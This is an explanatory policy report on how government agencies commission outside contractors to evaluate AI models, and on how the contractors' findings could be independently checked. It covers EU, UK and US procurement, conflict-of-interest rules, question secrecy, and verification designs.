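# Independent checks on AI evaluations produced by a regulator's contractors

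## How regulators hire outside evaluators of AI, and what checking their work means

An AI evaluation is a structured test or study of an AI system's abilities, performance or risks that ends in a reported finding. The companies that build AI systems evaluate their own products. Governments have also tested AI systems since 2023, and regulators now pay outside organisations for much of that work, including writing test questions, running models on them, and working out what a score would mean for public safety. The result can carry legal weight, because a regulator may rely on it when it asks a company to restrict a model.

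The commissioning agency, which may be a regulator or a government institute, orders an evaluation and uses the result. The contractor is the outside organisation that builds or runs the evaluation, and the developer is the company that made the AI system. A reviewer checks the contractor's evaluation and had no part in producing it. Whether a reviewer can do this depends on which records the other parties will hand over, and on who chose and paid each party.

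### From order to decision

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur overcome the practical obstacles of virology lab work. It starts with a risk model, which is a detailed account of how something the AI system can do could lead to harm in the world. Ideally it also sets a threshold, a test result at which it will act. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, that nobody can translate a score into an assessment of risk without a detailed risk model.

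The contractor then builds the test. The cheapest kind is a set of questions or tasks that software can score. In an agent test, the model uses tools to work through a job with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find a string hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, domain experts try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people limited to existing tools such as internet search. For any of these tests, the contractor also needs a baseline, such as the score of human experts or an older model, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing whether a trained virologist gets 40% or 90%.

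Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, time and extra training to get a model's best performance in an evaluation. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. But if evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, the result is too high, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much from a model as a motivated user would.

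Human experts then grade the answers, or another language model does so using a rubric, which lists what a right or partly right answer must contain. AISI calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. The contractor then writes up the findings, and the agency decides what to do. AISI advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. But rigorous testing is hard to fit into a tight schedule, especially before a model's release, so the institute planned its own work in tiers. Automated tests take a few days. A worrying or surprising result triggers one to two weeks of manual work, and a serious one triggers full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can last several weeks.

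Each step produces records, and different parties hold them. The table shows who holds each record by default, based on who does the work, but a contract can change any of these defaults.

| Step | Who does it | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Agency, often with the contractor | Risk model, scenarios, threshold | Agency and contractor; some parts may be classified |
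| Building the test | Contractor | Questions, answer keys, rubrics, discarded drafts, baseline scores | Contractor, and the agency for whatever the contract makes the contractor deliver |
| Running the model | Contractor or agency, with access from the developer | Prompts, settings, transcripts | Whoever ran the test, and possibly the developer if the queries passed through its servers |
| Grading | Contractor's experts or software | Item-level data: every question, answer and grade | Contractor |
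| Reporting | Contractor | Total scores, margins of error, interpretation | Agency, which usually decides who else may read it |
| Acting | Agency | The decision and its reasons | Agency, the developer, sometimes the public |

Outsiders are most likely to see the report, which contains the least raw material. The discarded drafts probably matter more than they seem to, because a contractor that wrote 600 questions and kept 200 made 400 small decisions about what the test would measure, and the finished question set doesn't show them.

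### What the European Commission has ordered

The largest public example so far comes from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets the AI Office monitor compliance (Article 89) and evaluate models (Article 92), and it lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict the availability of a model (Article 93). In spring 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the AI Office would soon seek contractors to support this work, in a tender worth €9,080,000. When the call opened in July, the procurement site licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) listed an estimated value of €9,330,000. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and bids closed on 25 August, according to Werner (2025), in *EU AI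 Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

The Commission divided the tender into six lots. Five cover one risk each: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI systems, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. Lot 6 buys software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents. The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists the same tasks for all five risk lots, though their scope varies. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They build new evaluation tools, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a reference procedure and a reporting template. They also carry out complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies, and regularly brief the AI Office on new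 models and new elicitation techniques.

Two items in that list bear directly on checking. First, the contractor that builds the test also helps set the threshold above which a result counts as alarming. This is practical because the same experts know both subjects, but one mistaken idea about how an attack works could shape both the questions and the threshold, and the two would still agree with each other. Second, the contractor must supply new tools that are "private to the Commission". Developers cannot train their models, by accident or otherwise, on a held-out test, whose questions stay secret, but the secrecy also hides the questions from people who might have noticed that some were bad. Any specialist can inspect the public tests that the contractors include in the framework, so the same risk assessment may combine these with tests that almost no specialist can see.

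Two of the winning consortia announced their selection in early February 2026. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the CBRN lot for three years, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI will supply threat models and benchmarks and also assess frontier models, so the consortium takes part in nearly every step before the regulator's decision. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming in the manipulation lot.

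The sociotechnical lot went to the consultancy Technopolis Group, with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. According to Technopolis Group's announcement, *AI safety project work* (2026), the work starts in January and ends in late 2028. The work includes a "technical compliance toolkit" and evaluations on demand.

There is little public information on conflicts of interest. The notice's description of the work has no term on them, and neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis mentions them in announcing its award. The European Commission's *Tender Specifications* for a separate tender from the same directorate, for two public chatbots, list a declaration on the absence of conflicting interests. Bidders for the safety work probably signed something similar. A tie to a developer would surely count as a conflict under such a declaration,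 but having written one of the tests that the consortium now recommends might not.

The Commission intends to go beyond this tender. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) presented a plan on AI and cybersecurity that includes an "EU evaluation capacity" to strengthen third-party assessment and support the AI Office as regulator. In its press release, the European Commission (2026) promised a dedicated call to set up this capacity.

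### What British agencies have ordered

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so DSIT is the buyer on its contracts. DSIT began outsourcing early. *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) is its procurement notice for one phase of a project on what the spread of AI cyber capabilities would mean for national security. Another DSIT requirement, *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research*, illustrates what a contractor delivers. DSIT wanted a plan for a full suite of evaluations, with an argument for why the suite was comprehensive, and the question sets themselves, with an argument for why each was a robust test of the relevant capability. It also wanted advice on how to use them and feedback on other evaluations that DSIT produced itself.

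Those written justifications would be very useful to a reviewer because they explain, before any model has a score, why the contractor thinks the test measures what it should.

The biggest of these contracts is DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). DSIT received 18 bids and awarded the contract to Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July 2025 for £5 million, twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million. Quality counted for 70% of the award decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The contractor is to help AISI deliver research and evaluations for "key decision-makers", a description that could cover anything from writing a literature review to running the tests.

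In October 2025, under a much smaller contract, DSIT paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review AISI's own risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the award notice, records a single bid and an award without competition, on the ground that for technical reasons no other supplier could do the work. The contract shows that an outside check on a government evaluator's methods has already been bought, but DSIT, which runs AISI, chose and paid the reviewer. The review also concerned AISI's methods in general, not whether a particular finding about a particular model was right.

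Other British notices cover different work, though they look similar. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, hired the company Advai in September 2025 for £280,560. The procurement record from the Cabinet Office (2025) describes expert support for a service in which financial firms work through the risks of their own AI systems before and during live use. The regulator hired an outside AI evaluator, but mostly to provide advice and methods. The record lists the conflict-of-interest document as "Not published".

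In December 2025, DSIT ordered a six-month study of AI adoption and risks in critical national infrastructure from the research institute RAND Europe. The study includes no model tests, but DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025) shows the terms on which it buys such work. DSIT treats the supplier's technical bid and cost breakdown as commercially sensitive for the length of the contract. In a technical bid, a supplier normally explains how it plans to do the job, so an outsider could not compare that plan with what the supplier later did. The order form's audit clause lets DSIT, or an auditor acting under its direction, inspect how the supplier protects personal data, but it does not cover whether the findings are sound.

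SecureBio (2026) described its share of the EU's CBRN lot as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For the Commission, it will write custom evaluations, build infrastructure, carry out quality assurance and human baselining, and supply ready-made tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test. If the US and EU later report the same finding about a model's biological skills, how far the two reports count as separate evidence would depend on how much of the testing on each side came from SecureBio.

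### Why agencies use contractors

An agency does not have to hire anyone to get an evaluation built. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four ways to do it.

A government institute can develop an evaluation alone. This protects sensitive information, allows the use of classified material and keeps the work independent of AI companies, but it is expensive and does nothing to help a wider field of evaluators grow. The institute can instead develop the evaluation jointly with contractors, who bring specialised expertise, while the government keeps oversight and can still use classified material. This is also expensive, and coordination takes effort. Governments or companies can also fund third parties to work independently. Grants allow experimentation and let several groups replicate each other's work, but quality control is weaker and there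 is less public accountability. AI companies can also build the evaluations themselves. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have a clear conflict of interest.

The EU tender and the big AISI contract fit the joint model best. The Commission also uses grants. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04* reproduces a grant call for research into new methods of assessing general-purpose models. The call is meant to support the AI Office's evaluations and to make it easier for developers to evaluate their own models.

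Thurnherr and colleagues argue for going outside government mainly because private organisations have much of the expertise and can act faster. Public agencies tend to spend cautiously and are slow to build capacity in a new field, while small companies make their living from such niches. But they would not outsource every evaluation. They would keep development inside government for a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because that work could involve classified information and deep access to the model. For an uplift study that uses only unclassified biology, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require AI companies to develop evaluations, provided that others can verify them.

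Their scheme for deciding who should build an evaluation gives considerable weight to verifiability. When a capable builder's interests differ from the public's, they want the agency to ask whether it would notice if the evaluation did not work, and how soon. They expect verification to be easier when the builder documents the development process, follows existing standards, or uses a method that other researchers have replicated. They also point out that interpreting a result correctly can require extensive knowledge of how the builder developed the test, which is a good reason to let a reviewer see more than the final scores.

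However, their comparison doesn't consider that the agency might itself prefer one answer to another. They credit only development by government with independence, by which they mean independence from AI companies, and they treat the agency as the party that guards against bias.

### Independent of whom

FAR.AI calls itself an independent nonprofit, and AISI wrote that third-party evaluators often get their legitimacy from independence. "Independence" can refer to at least three different relationships, and an evaluator can be independent in one but not in another.

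Independence from the developer means that the evaluator has no money, ownership, staff or other ties linking it to the company under evaluation. Most of the existing discussion is about this. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that an evaluator that lives on repeat business from AI companies will drift towards favourable assessments. The AI Office was still collecting views on the problem in mid-2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on independence and qualification requirements for evaluators whom developers hire. (The call explicitly left out the experts whom the Commission may appoint itself, to whom separate provisions of the Act apply.)

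A government contract removes the evaluator's need to please a developer, at least for that job, but the evaluator may still have indirect ties to developer money. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research programme run by AISI, and that Microsoft added further support. The programme funds research grants and has no stated connection with AISI's testing of OpenAI's models, which gives little reason to think the money affects any finding. It is still a financial tie, and a search of the contractor's own accounts would miss it because it runs through the agency.

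A contractor is independent of the agency that commissions its work if it is free to reach and report findings the agency would not welcome. Which findings are unwelcome depends on the agency. A regulator that has opened a case against a developer may hope for evidence of danger, while a ministry trying to attract AI investment may hope for the opposite. An institute that has to justify its budget might prefer a finding that calls for more testing. In the arrangements described above, the agency pays the contractor, helps set the thresholds, receives the report and can offer the next contract. This does not show that any contractor has ever changed a result to suit an agency, but it does mean that proving a contractor has no ties to developers is not enough to establish its independence from the agency.

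The third relationship is between the evaluator and its own earlier work. Such overlaps arise easily in a field this young and small. SecureBio will add its own virology test to the Commission's framework, and its tasks include quality assurance. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can show compliance with the AI Act, and will now build tools to support the Act's enforcement. SaferAI has reviewed AISI's methods and belongs to a consortium that builds evaluations for the Commission. These overlaps don't imply that anyone acted improperly, but people find it hard to see faults in something they made, and harder to report them to a customer who has just bought it.

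### Four depths of checking

"Independent review" can mean anything from spending an afternoon reading a report to running a new study for months. To see the differences, suppose a contractor asks a model 200 questions about virology troubleshooting. An automatic grader marks 102 answers (51%) correct, and the agency's threshold is 50%.

The shallowest check is to read the report. The reviewer asks whether the conclusion follows from the figures and whether the method makes sense on paper. This can already catch a good deal. If the 200 questions are a random sample from all the questions that the contractor could have asked, the standard error of the score is

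$$\sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

so the 95% margin is about seven percentage points either way. The model's underlying score could plausibly be 44% or 58%. A reviewer needs nothing beyond the report to see that "the model exceeds the threshold" is too strong.

Rerunning goes further. The reviewer repeats the contractor's analysis with the contractor's own data and code to see whether the result is the same. This requires the item-level data, and it catches slips such as a question counted twice, a dropped batch of answers, or a formula that does not match its description. But it also reproduces any fault in the data. Suppose the automatic grader marks 10% of wrong answers as right and 5% of right answers as wrong. If the true share of right answers is *p*, the reported score will on average be 0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*). A model that really got 48% would then score 50.8%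 on average, or about 102 answers in 200. A reviewer who reruns the code on those 102 answers will get the same score and wrongly confirm that the model crossed the threshold.

A reviewer can find that error only by repeating the measurement and collecting new data. Using the original method, the reviewer could get new grades from human virologists, run the model again, or write new questions to the same specification. This requires the questions, the rubric and the elicitation set-up. A second run also requires access to the same version of the model, which only the developer may be able to give. Even evaluators do not routinely repeat their own measurements. AISI noted that in red-teaming it usually tests each scenario only once.

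The most thorough check is to investigate the same question by a different method. Instead of reusing the evaluator's test questions, the reviewer might run an uplift study to see whether amateurs with the model do better at a harmless stand-in task than amateurs with a search engine. Only a different method can reveal that a test works as designed but measures the wrong thing. AISI treats its own automated tests as indicators whose results should correlate with those of red-teaming and uplift studies, and it warns that human studies take too much time and care to cover every capability of concern. If the evaluator applies the second method itself, however, no independent reviewer has checked the work.

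A deeper check is not always more useful. If an uplift study contradicts a question-based test, somebody still has to go back to the item-level data to find out which is wrong and where the mistake lies. The depth of a check also affects who can do it. When a test is private to the Commission, outsiders need its permission to see the questions, code and individual grades. Without that permission, they can't rerun the analysis or repeat the measurement on the same questions. They can still read whatever report the Commission publishes, which is the cheapest kind of check, or run an entirely separate study on any model on the market, which is the most expensive.

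## The case for relying on the agency's own safeguards

The agency that ordered a contractor's evaluation is the simplest choice to check it. The agency knows what it asked for because it wrote or agreed to the risk model and the threshold. It can read draft questions before any model is tested on them, send weak ones back, and refuse to pay for work that falls short of the contract. An outside reviewer usually arrives when the work is finished and can't make the contractor fix anything.

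A regulator can also compel a developer to cooperate. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a page of its guide to the AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a developer that refuses access faces a fine. No university group has that power, so a reviewer who wanted to test the same version of the model might have to ask the agency for help anyway.

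The agency also has to defend its decisions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The developer gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, apart from the Commission's internal documents, if they agree not to pass it on. The developer can then challenge the fine in court. So when an evaluation leads to a fine, the developer, which has the strongest motive to find mistakes, gets a chance to look for them.

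Extra review also takes time. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep it off the market on a prima facie finding (one that looks right on first examination), before it opens proceedings. An outside review lasting several weeks would prevent the Commission from acting that quickly.

All of this assumes a competent agency, and agencies hire contractors partly because they are short of specialists. But recognising poor work takes less expertise than producing good work. An agency with a few good chemists could notice errors in the answer key to a chemistry test, even if it couldn't write the whole test itself.

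### Why agencies keep the questions secret

Leaked questions can make a test unreliable. Suppose a test has 600 questions and a model can answer half of them without having seen them before. If 200 questions leak with their answers and the model memorises them during training, it will get those 200 right plus half of the other 400, which raises its score from 50% to 67%. In general, if the model can answer a share *p* of the questions by itself and has memorised a random share *c*, its expected score is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*).

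A leak can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer that got hold of a test of dangerous knowledge could train its model to refuse those questions, or to answer them badly, without removing the underlying ability. The agency might not notice either distortion from the scores, and it would have to pay experts to write new questions.

The other reason for secrecy is that the test material may be dangerous. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023) recounts how Fabio Urbina and colleagues used deep learning to predict new, highly toxic molecules. Their model generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and novel compounds with higher predicted toxicity. A set of test questions contains far less information, but a good question about weapons chemistry identifies a step where amateurs get stuck, and the answer key explains how to get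 past it. The item-level data might be even more dangerous, because they record which commercial model helps most with each step.

These are strong arguments against publishing the questions, but weaker ones against letting one vetted reviewer read them in the agency's offices. An agency could reply that every extra reader might leak the questions, and that nobody can undo a leak.

### DualChem

DualChem, a recent American test, has several of the features that this argument recommends. The company Scale AI released it in October 2026 as the first test from its partnership with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISSI stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which was first called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI.

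*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, including molecular design, synthesis and purification. Each is "dual-use", meaning that a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm might ask it. Chemistry experts wrote the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. CAISSI and other government specialists informed the test's scope and question categories. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government also chose chemistry as the subject.

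Scale ran more than 30 models on the test. They averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also measured uplift. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model's help and about 48% with it. The models often identified a question as dual-use and still gave a substantive answer. Their ratings of how serious the risk was agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

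Scale keeps the questions private. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they score well without a matching gain in general ability. Fenkell argued that governments therefore need their own tests, built from material no model has seen. As with the Commission's private tests, outsiders can then check little beyond the margin of error, which is about four percentage points either way for a score of 67% on 600 questions. The public depends on Scale's reviewers and CAISSI to catch errors in the answer key.

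The secrecy is also incomplete. An evaluator normally sends its questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model, and Scale tested models from across the industry. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off its logs during an evaluation, but Scale would have to negotiate for this. Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI. There is no sign that any DualChem question has leaked, but trusting the scores requires trusting Scale's internal barriers as well as the government's.

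Scale and CAISSI work under a cooperative research and development agreement, signed in February 2025, which lets a government body and a company do research together. Scale is therefore not a contractor in the ordinary sense. In a purchase contract, the agency specifies a product, pays for it, and can reject it if it is bad. Under the US law on cooperative research agreements, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities to the joint work, but may not pay its partner, so CAISSI has no payment to withhold. It could decline to use the test if it thought the test was poor, but that gives it much less influence while the work is still going on.

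One advantage of the lack of a fee is that Scale doesn't need CAISSI's money to finish the job, though it may still want CAISSI's goodwill. Fenkell said Scale could build similar tests in any domain the government cares about, to give it "a true governmentwide testing capacity".

FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that the original agreement also let companies have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. The institute couldn't act on bad results that a company withheld. So DualChem is decent evidence that an agency can steer a test and keep it secret, but little evidence about whether it can reject poor work.

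### How the European Commission screens its experts

The Commission has written down more of its safeguards. Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755 covers the independence of the experts it appoints to evaluate models, and Article 4 covers how it selects them.

Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, governance, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any earlier appointment of the expert to evaluate models for the Commission, and the expert's contracts with any developer, including the one under evaluation, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The expert must stay independent throughout the appointment, keep confidential information secret, and maintain adequate security.

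Each expert also makes a declaration covering any interest that people might reasonably think compromises the expert's independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The declaration's content comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the AI Act's scientific panel of up to 60 experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission has to publish panel members' declarations, but Article 3 contains no such duty for evaluators from outside the panel.

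| Tie | Treatment under Article 3 |
|---|---|
| Owners, managers, staff or resources shared with a developer | The Commission must consider it |
| Contract with any developer in the past 12 months | The Commission must consider it |
| Contract with a developer that ended two years ago | The Commission may consider it |
| Close relative who works for a developer | The expert should declare it if it could cast doubt on independence |
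| Hope of a future job with a developer | No specific rule, though the declaration might cover it |
| Earlier evaluation for the Commission | The Commission must consider it |
| Other paid work for the Commission, such as writing the test | No specific rule |
| Hope of further work from the Commission | No specific rule |

The rules cover most of the obvious ties to developers. If Scale applied, for instance, the Commission would have to consider the large stake that Meta, itself a developer, bought in the company in June 2025. The Commission would still have discretion. An expert must be independent of developers, but the listed ties are factors in judging that independence, and none of them automatically disqualifies an applicant. One practical reason is that an evaluator that pays for ordinary access to a commercial model has a contract with its developer, so a flat ban on contracts would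 disqualify almost everyone who does this work.

A developer can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert fails to meet the criteria, but it has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment on three grounds: a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, the expert has failed to protect confidential information, or the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The last ground refers to observations under paragraph 4, but paragraph 5 is the one that allows them, which looks like a drafting slip.) Bad work is not a ground in itself. The criteria do include an ability to work accurately, so a developer could cite a botched evaluation as proof that the expert lacks it, but that proof would have to meet the "manifestly and unequivocally" standard.

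Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to choose and appoint an expert. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and it may turn the applicants into a standing list from which it later picks people without another selection procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can run a procurement procedure, much as it did for the contracts that the FAR.AI and Technopolis consortia won before this regulation existed.

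The rules do much less to address dependence on the Commission. The only direct reference is to previous appointments, which Article 3 oddly lists among the factors for judging independence from *developers*. The Commission could treat a string of past appointments as a warning that the expert now depends on it for income, or equally as reassurance, because it has already vetted the expert. The rules set no limit on repeat appointments, and the standing list makes them easy. Neither article gives an expert the right to publish a finding that the Commission dislikes.

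Members of the scientific panel have somewhat better protection than outside evaluators, because Article 68(4) of the AI Act forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. Article 92 applies only the selection criteria in Article 68(2) to outside evaluators, so the ban on instructions does not clearly extend to them.

The panel also introduces a conflict of interest. A majority of its members can issue an alert about a model, which may lead the Commission to order an evaluation. The Commission may then appoint a member who voted for the alert to carry out the evaluation. If the appointment would compromise the member's current work for the panel, the Commission must give the panel work to someone else. No similar rule covers the conflict that arises when members evaluate whether an alert they voted for was justified.

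### American rules on contractors' conflicts

Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, covers organisational conflicts of interest. It aims to keep conflicting roles from biasing a contractor's judgement and to prevent unfair advantages in competitions for contracts. It applies to nonprofits as well as companies. The government rewrote the whole regulation in 2025, but the line-by-line comparison in Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025) shows that this subpart changed little except in wording, such as "must" for "shall". According to Bradley's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (2025), the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, set 15 January 2026 as the date for applying most of the rewritten parts, including Part 9.

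Under these rules, the contracting officer must look for conflicts as early as possible and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before awarding the contract. For a significant conflict, the officer must also write an analysis and get approval for a plan before inviting bids. This procedure is more definite than the EU's. However, the head of the agency or a senior delegate can waive any of the rules in writing, on the ground that applying them would not be in the government's interest.

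The provision titled *9.505-3 Providing evaluation services* concerns contractors that evaluate "offers", which are bids for government business. A contractor that tests a commercial chatbot for public safety is usually not judging a bid, so the agency would have to rely on the general principle about bias. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* lists the three kinds of conflict that courts and tribunals have identified: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity, and biased ground rules. A contractor that tests its own client's model would have impaired objectivity. Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps to write the terms of a competition and then enters it. The regulation normally stops a contractor from supplying services under a work statement it helped to write, with exceptions such as when it is the only possible source.

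These rules protect the government as a buyer. They do not specifically address a contractor that is biased towards its government client. Because they govern purchases, they also would not automatically apply to a cooperative research agreement like Scale's.

Congress ordered an update to the rules in 2022. Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* traces the law to public anger about a consultancy that had advised drug companies. The government published a proposed rule in January 2025, but that year's rewrite left it out. Bradley wrote that later policy would address the subject, and in the summer of 2026 the Office of Senator Ernst was still asking for a timetable. The agency's case relies partly on its accountability to legislators, yet legislators have waited almost four years for rules they voted for. Questioning an agency's test results is even harder for them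 when the agency has halted its public reports, as CAISI has.

Congress wrote much stricter rules for weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon system can't go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing, which means field tests under realistic combat conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests. According to OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, the Director comes from civilian life and needs the Senate's consent, and the President must explain any removal to both houses of Congress.

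The Director may not hire anyone to advise on testing a system if that person took part in developing, producing or testing it for the military or for another defence contractor. The Director can waive this ban in writing after taking steps to ensure impartiality, but the Pentagon's Inspector General must review every waiver and report on it. A separate ban, which FedLexGraph's *Chapter 307* reproduces, bars such contractors from helping to set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance and evaluating results. This second ban exempts contractors whose only involvement was testing for the federal government.

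An AI agency could copy much of this. It could bar anyone who had helped a developer build or test a model from setting the threshold for that model. It could also have an inspector outside the evaluation team review each exception, which neither Article 3 nor subpart 9.5 requires. But by exempting government testers, even this statute treats past work for the manufacturer's side as the danger and past testing for the government as harmless. It protects the Director against pressure from inside the government by requiring the President to explain a removal, but a contractor who disappoints the Director can still lose out on the next contract.

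### What screening people leaves unchecked

The main objection to the agency's case is that all these rules screen people without testing their results. A contractor can have no ties to any developer, declare every interest, and still report a wrong number. No declaration of interest would have revealed the faulty automatic grader in the earlier virology example. Neither Articles 3 and 4 nor subpart 9.5 requires anyone to look at the item-level data.

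The agency's best reply is that it has other safeguards besides screening, which is the only one it has to put in writing. Its own specialists can regrade a sample of answers before they accept the work. It can pay a second contractor to repeat the measurement under the same secrecy rules, which checks the result without making the questions public. If the finding could lead to a fine, the developer's experts can examine the file.

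This reply is persuasive for false alarms, because the developer has the money, the specialists and a strong reason to find the faulty grader. If the result is falsely reassuring, the developer has no reason to complain. The Commission would send no preliminary findings, so nobody would get access to the file. Only the agency would be left to question the result, which it may have been pleased to receive. It has a reason to question it, because it will take much of the blame if a model it judged safe later causes harm. A careful agency would order a second measurement, but neither the EU's rules for its experts nor the American purchasing rules require it to.

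## The case for reviewers the agency does not choose

Supporters of outside review argue that someone other than the agency should choose who checks a contractor's work. By the time a mistake could come to light, the agency has agreed to the test plan, accepted the report and perhaps acted on the result, so finding the mistake would be embarrassing. Even an agency that sincerely wants a good check will tend to pick reviewers it knows, whose methods resemble its own and who may well miss the same mistakes.

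Supporters of outside selection can accept nearly all of the agency's argument for secrecy, because keeping the questions secret means limiting how many people read them and under what conditions, but doesn't require the agency to choose those people. American fisheries regulators have long had an outside body, the Center for Independent Experts, choose the reviewers of their science.

A reviewer the agency did not choose still lacks independence if the agency controls everything the reviewer needs. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and access to models. They examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly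 independent. The international network of AI safety institutes has divided authority similarly in its joint tests. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institutes ran the models. A reviewer who uses the agency's computers and its account for the model could lose access to both halfway through a review. Supporters of outside reviewers therefore need rules about access and money as well as appointments.

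### A design for checking evaluators

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers an unusually detailed set of such rules. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government licenses or designates to assess companies' AI systems against stated criteria. In the paper's design, other bodies check the IVO. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in a bigger role for independent evaluators. The paper does not discuss evaluations that a regulator orders from a contractor, but a contractor does much the same job as an IVO, so most of the design can be tried on a contractor's work.

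Before any testing, the IVO writes a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The IVO must document and justify later changes, and must report the results of planned tests separately from anything it found by exploring further. In the earlier virology example, the plan would fix the threshold, the questions and the automatic grader before anyone saw the score. The contractor could still pick a bad grader, but if it tried three and reported the score it liked best, it would be breaking a plan that others could read.

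The plan also lists what information the IVO wants to see, where, and for how long. The oversight body that decides who qualifies as an IVO judges whether each request is proportionate to the question and the risk. It also checks the IVO's staff and its physical and computer security, or hires someone to do so. Secret material can stay in a "data vault", a controlled environment that restricts copying. An IVO that mishandles this material can lose its designation and face legal penalties. Kalkar and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent because it requires researchers who request data to show that they need it and that the request is proportionate.

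If the company objects to a request, it must propose an alternative. When the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a final, legally binding decision. Without an arbitrator, whoever holds the records can block a request by doing nothing. The design does not specify who appoints the arbitrators or how quickly they must decide. A government evaluation would raise a harder problem, because the agency itself might be the party refusing access. A legislature would have to give the arbitrators power over a public body, and it might not want to extend that power to classified material.

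Some records will still be unavailable, so the IVO must report what passed, what failed and what it could not assess, and "insufficient evidence" counts as a valid result. Otherwise a company could withhold the most damaging records and pass on the basis of the rest. In the paper's example, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's Office of the Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers, which impeded later audits. A reviewer of an AI evaluation could easily face the same problem, since the contractor usually holds the item-level data and the agency may never have asked for it.

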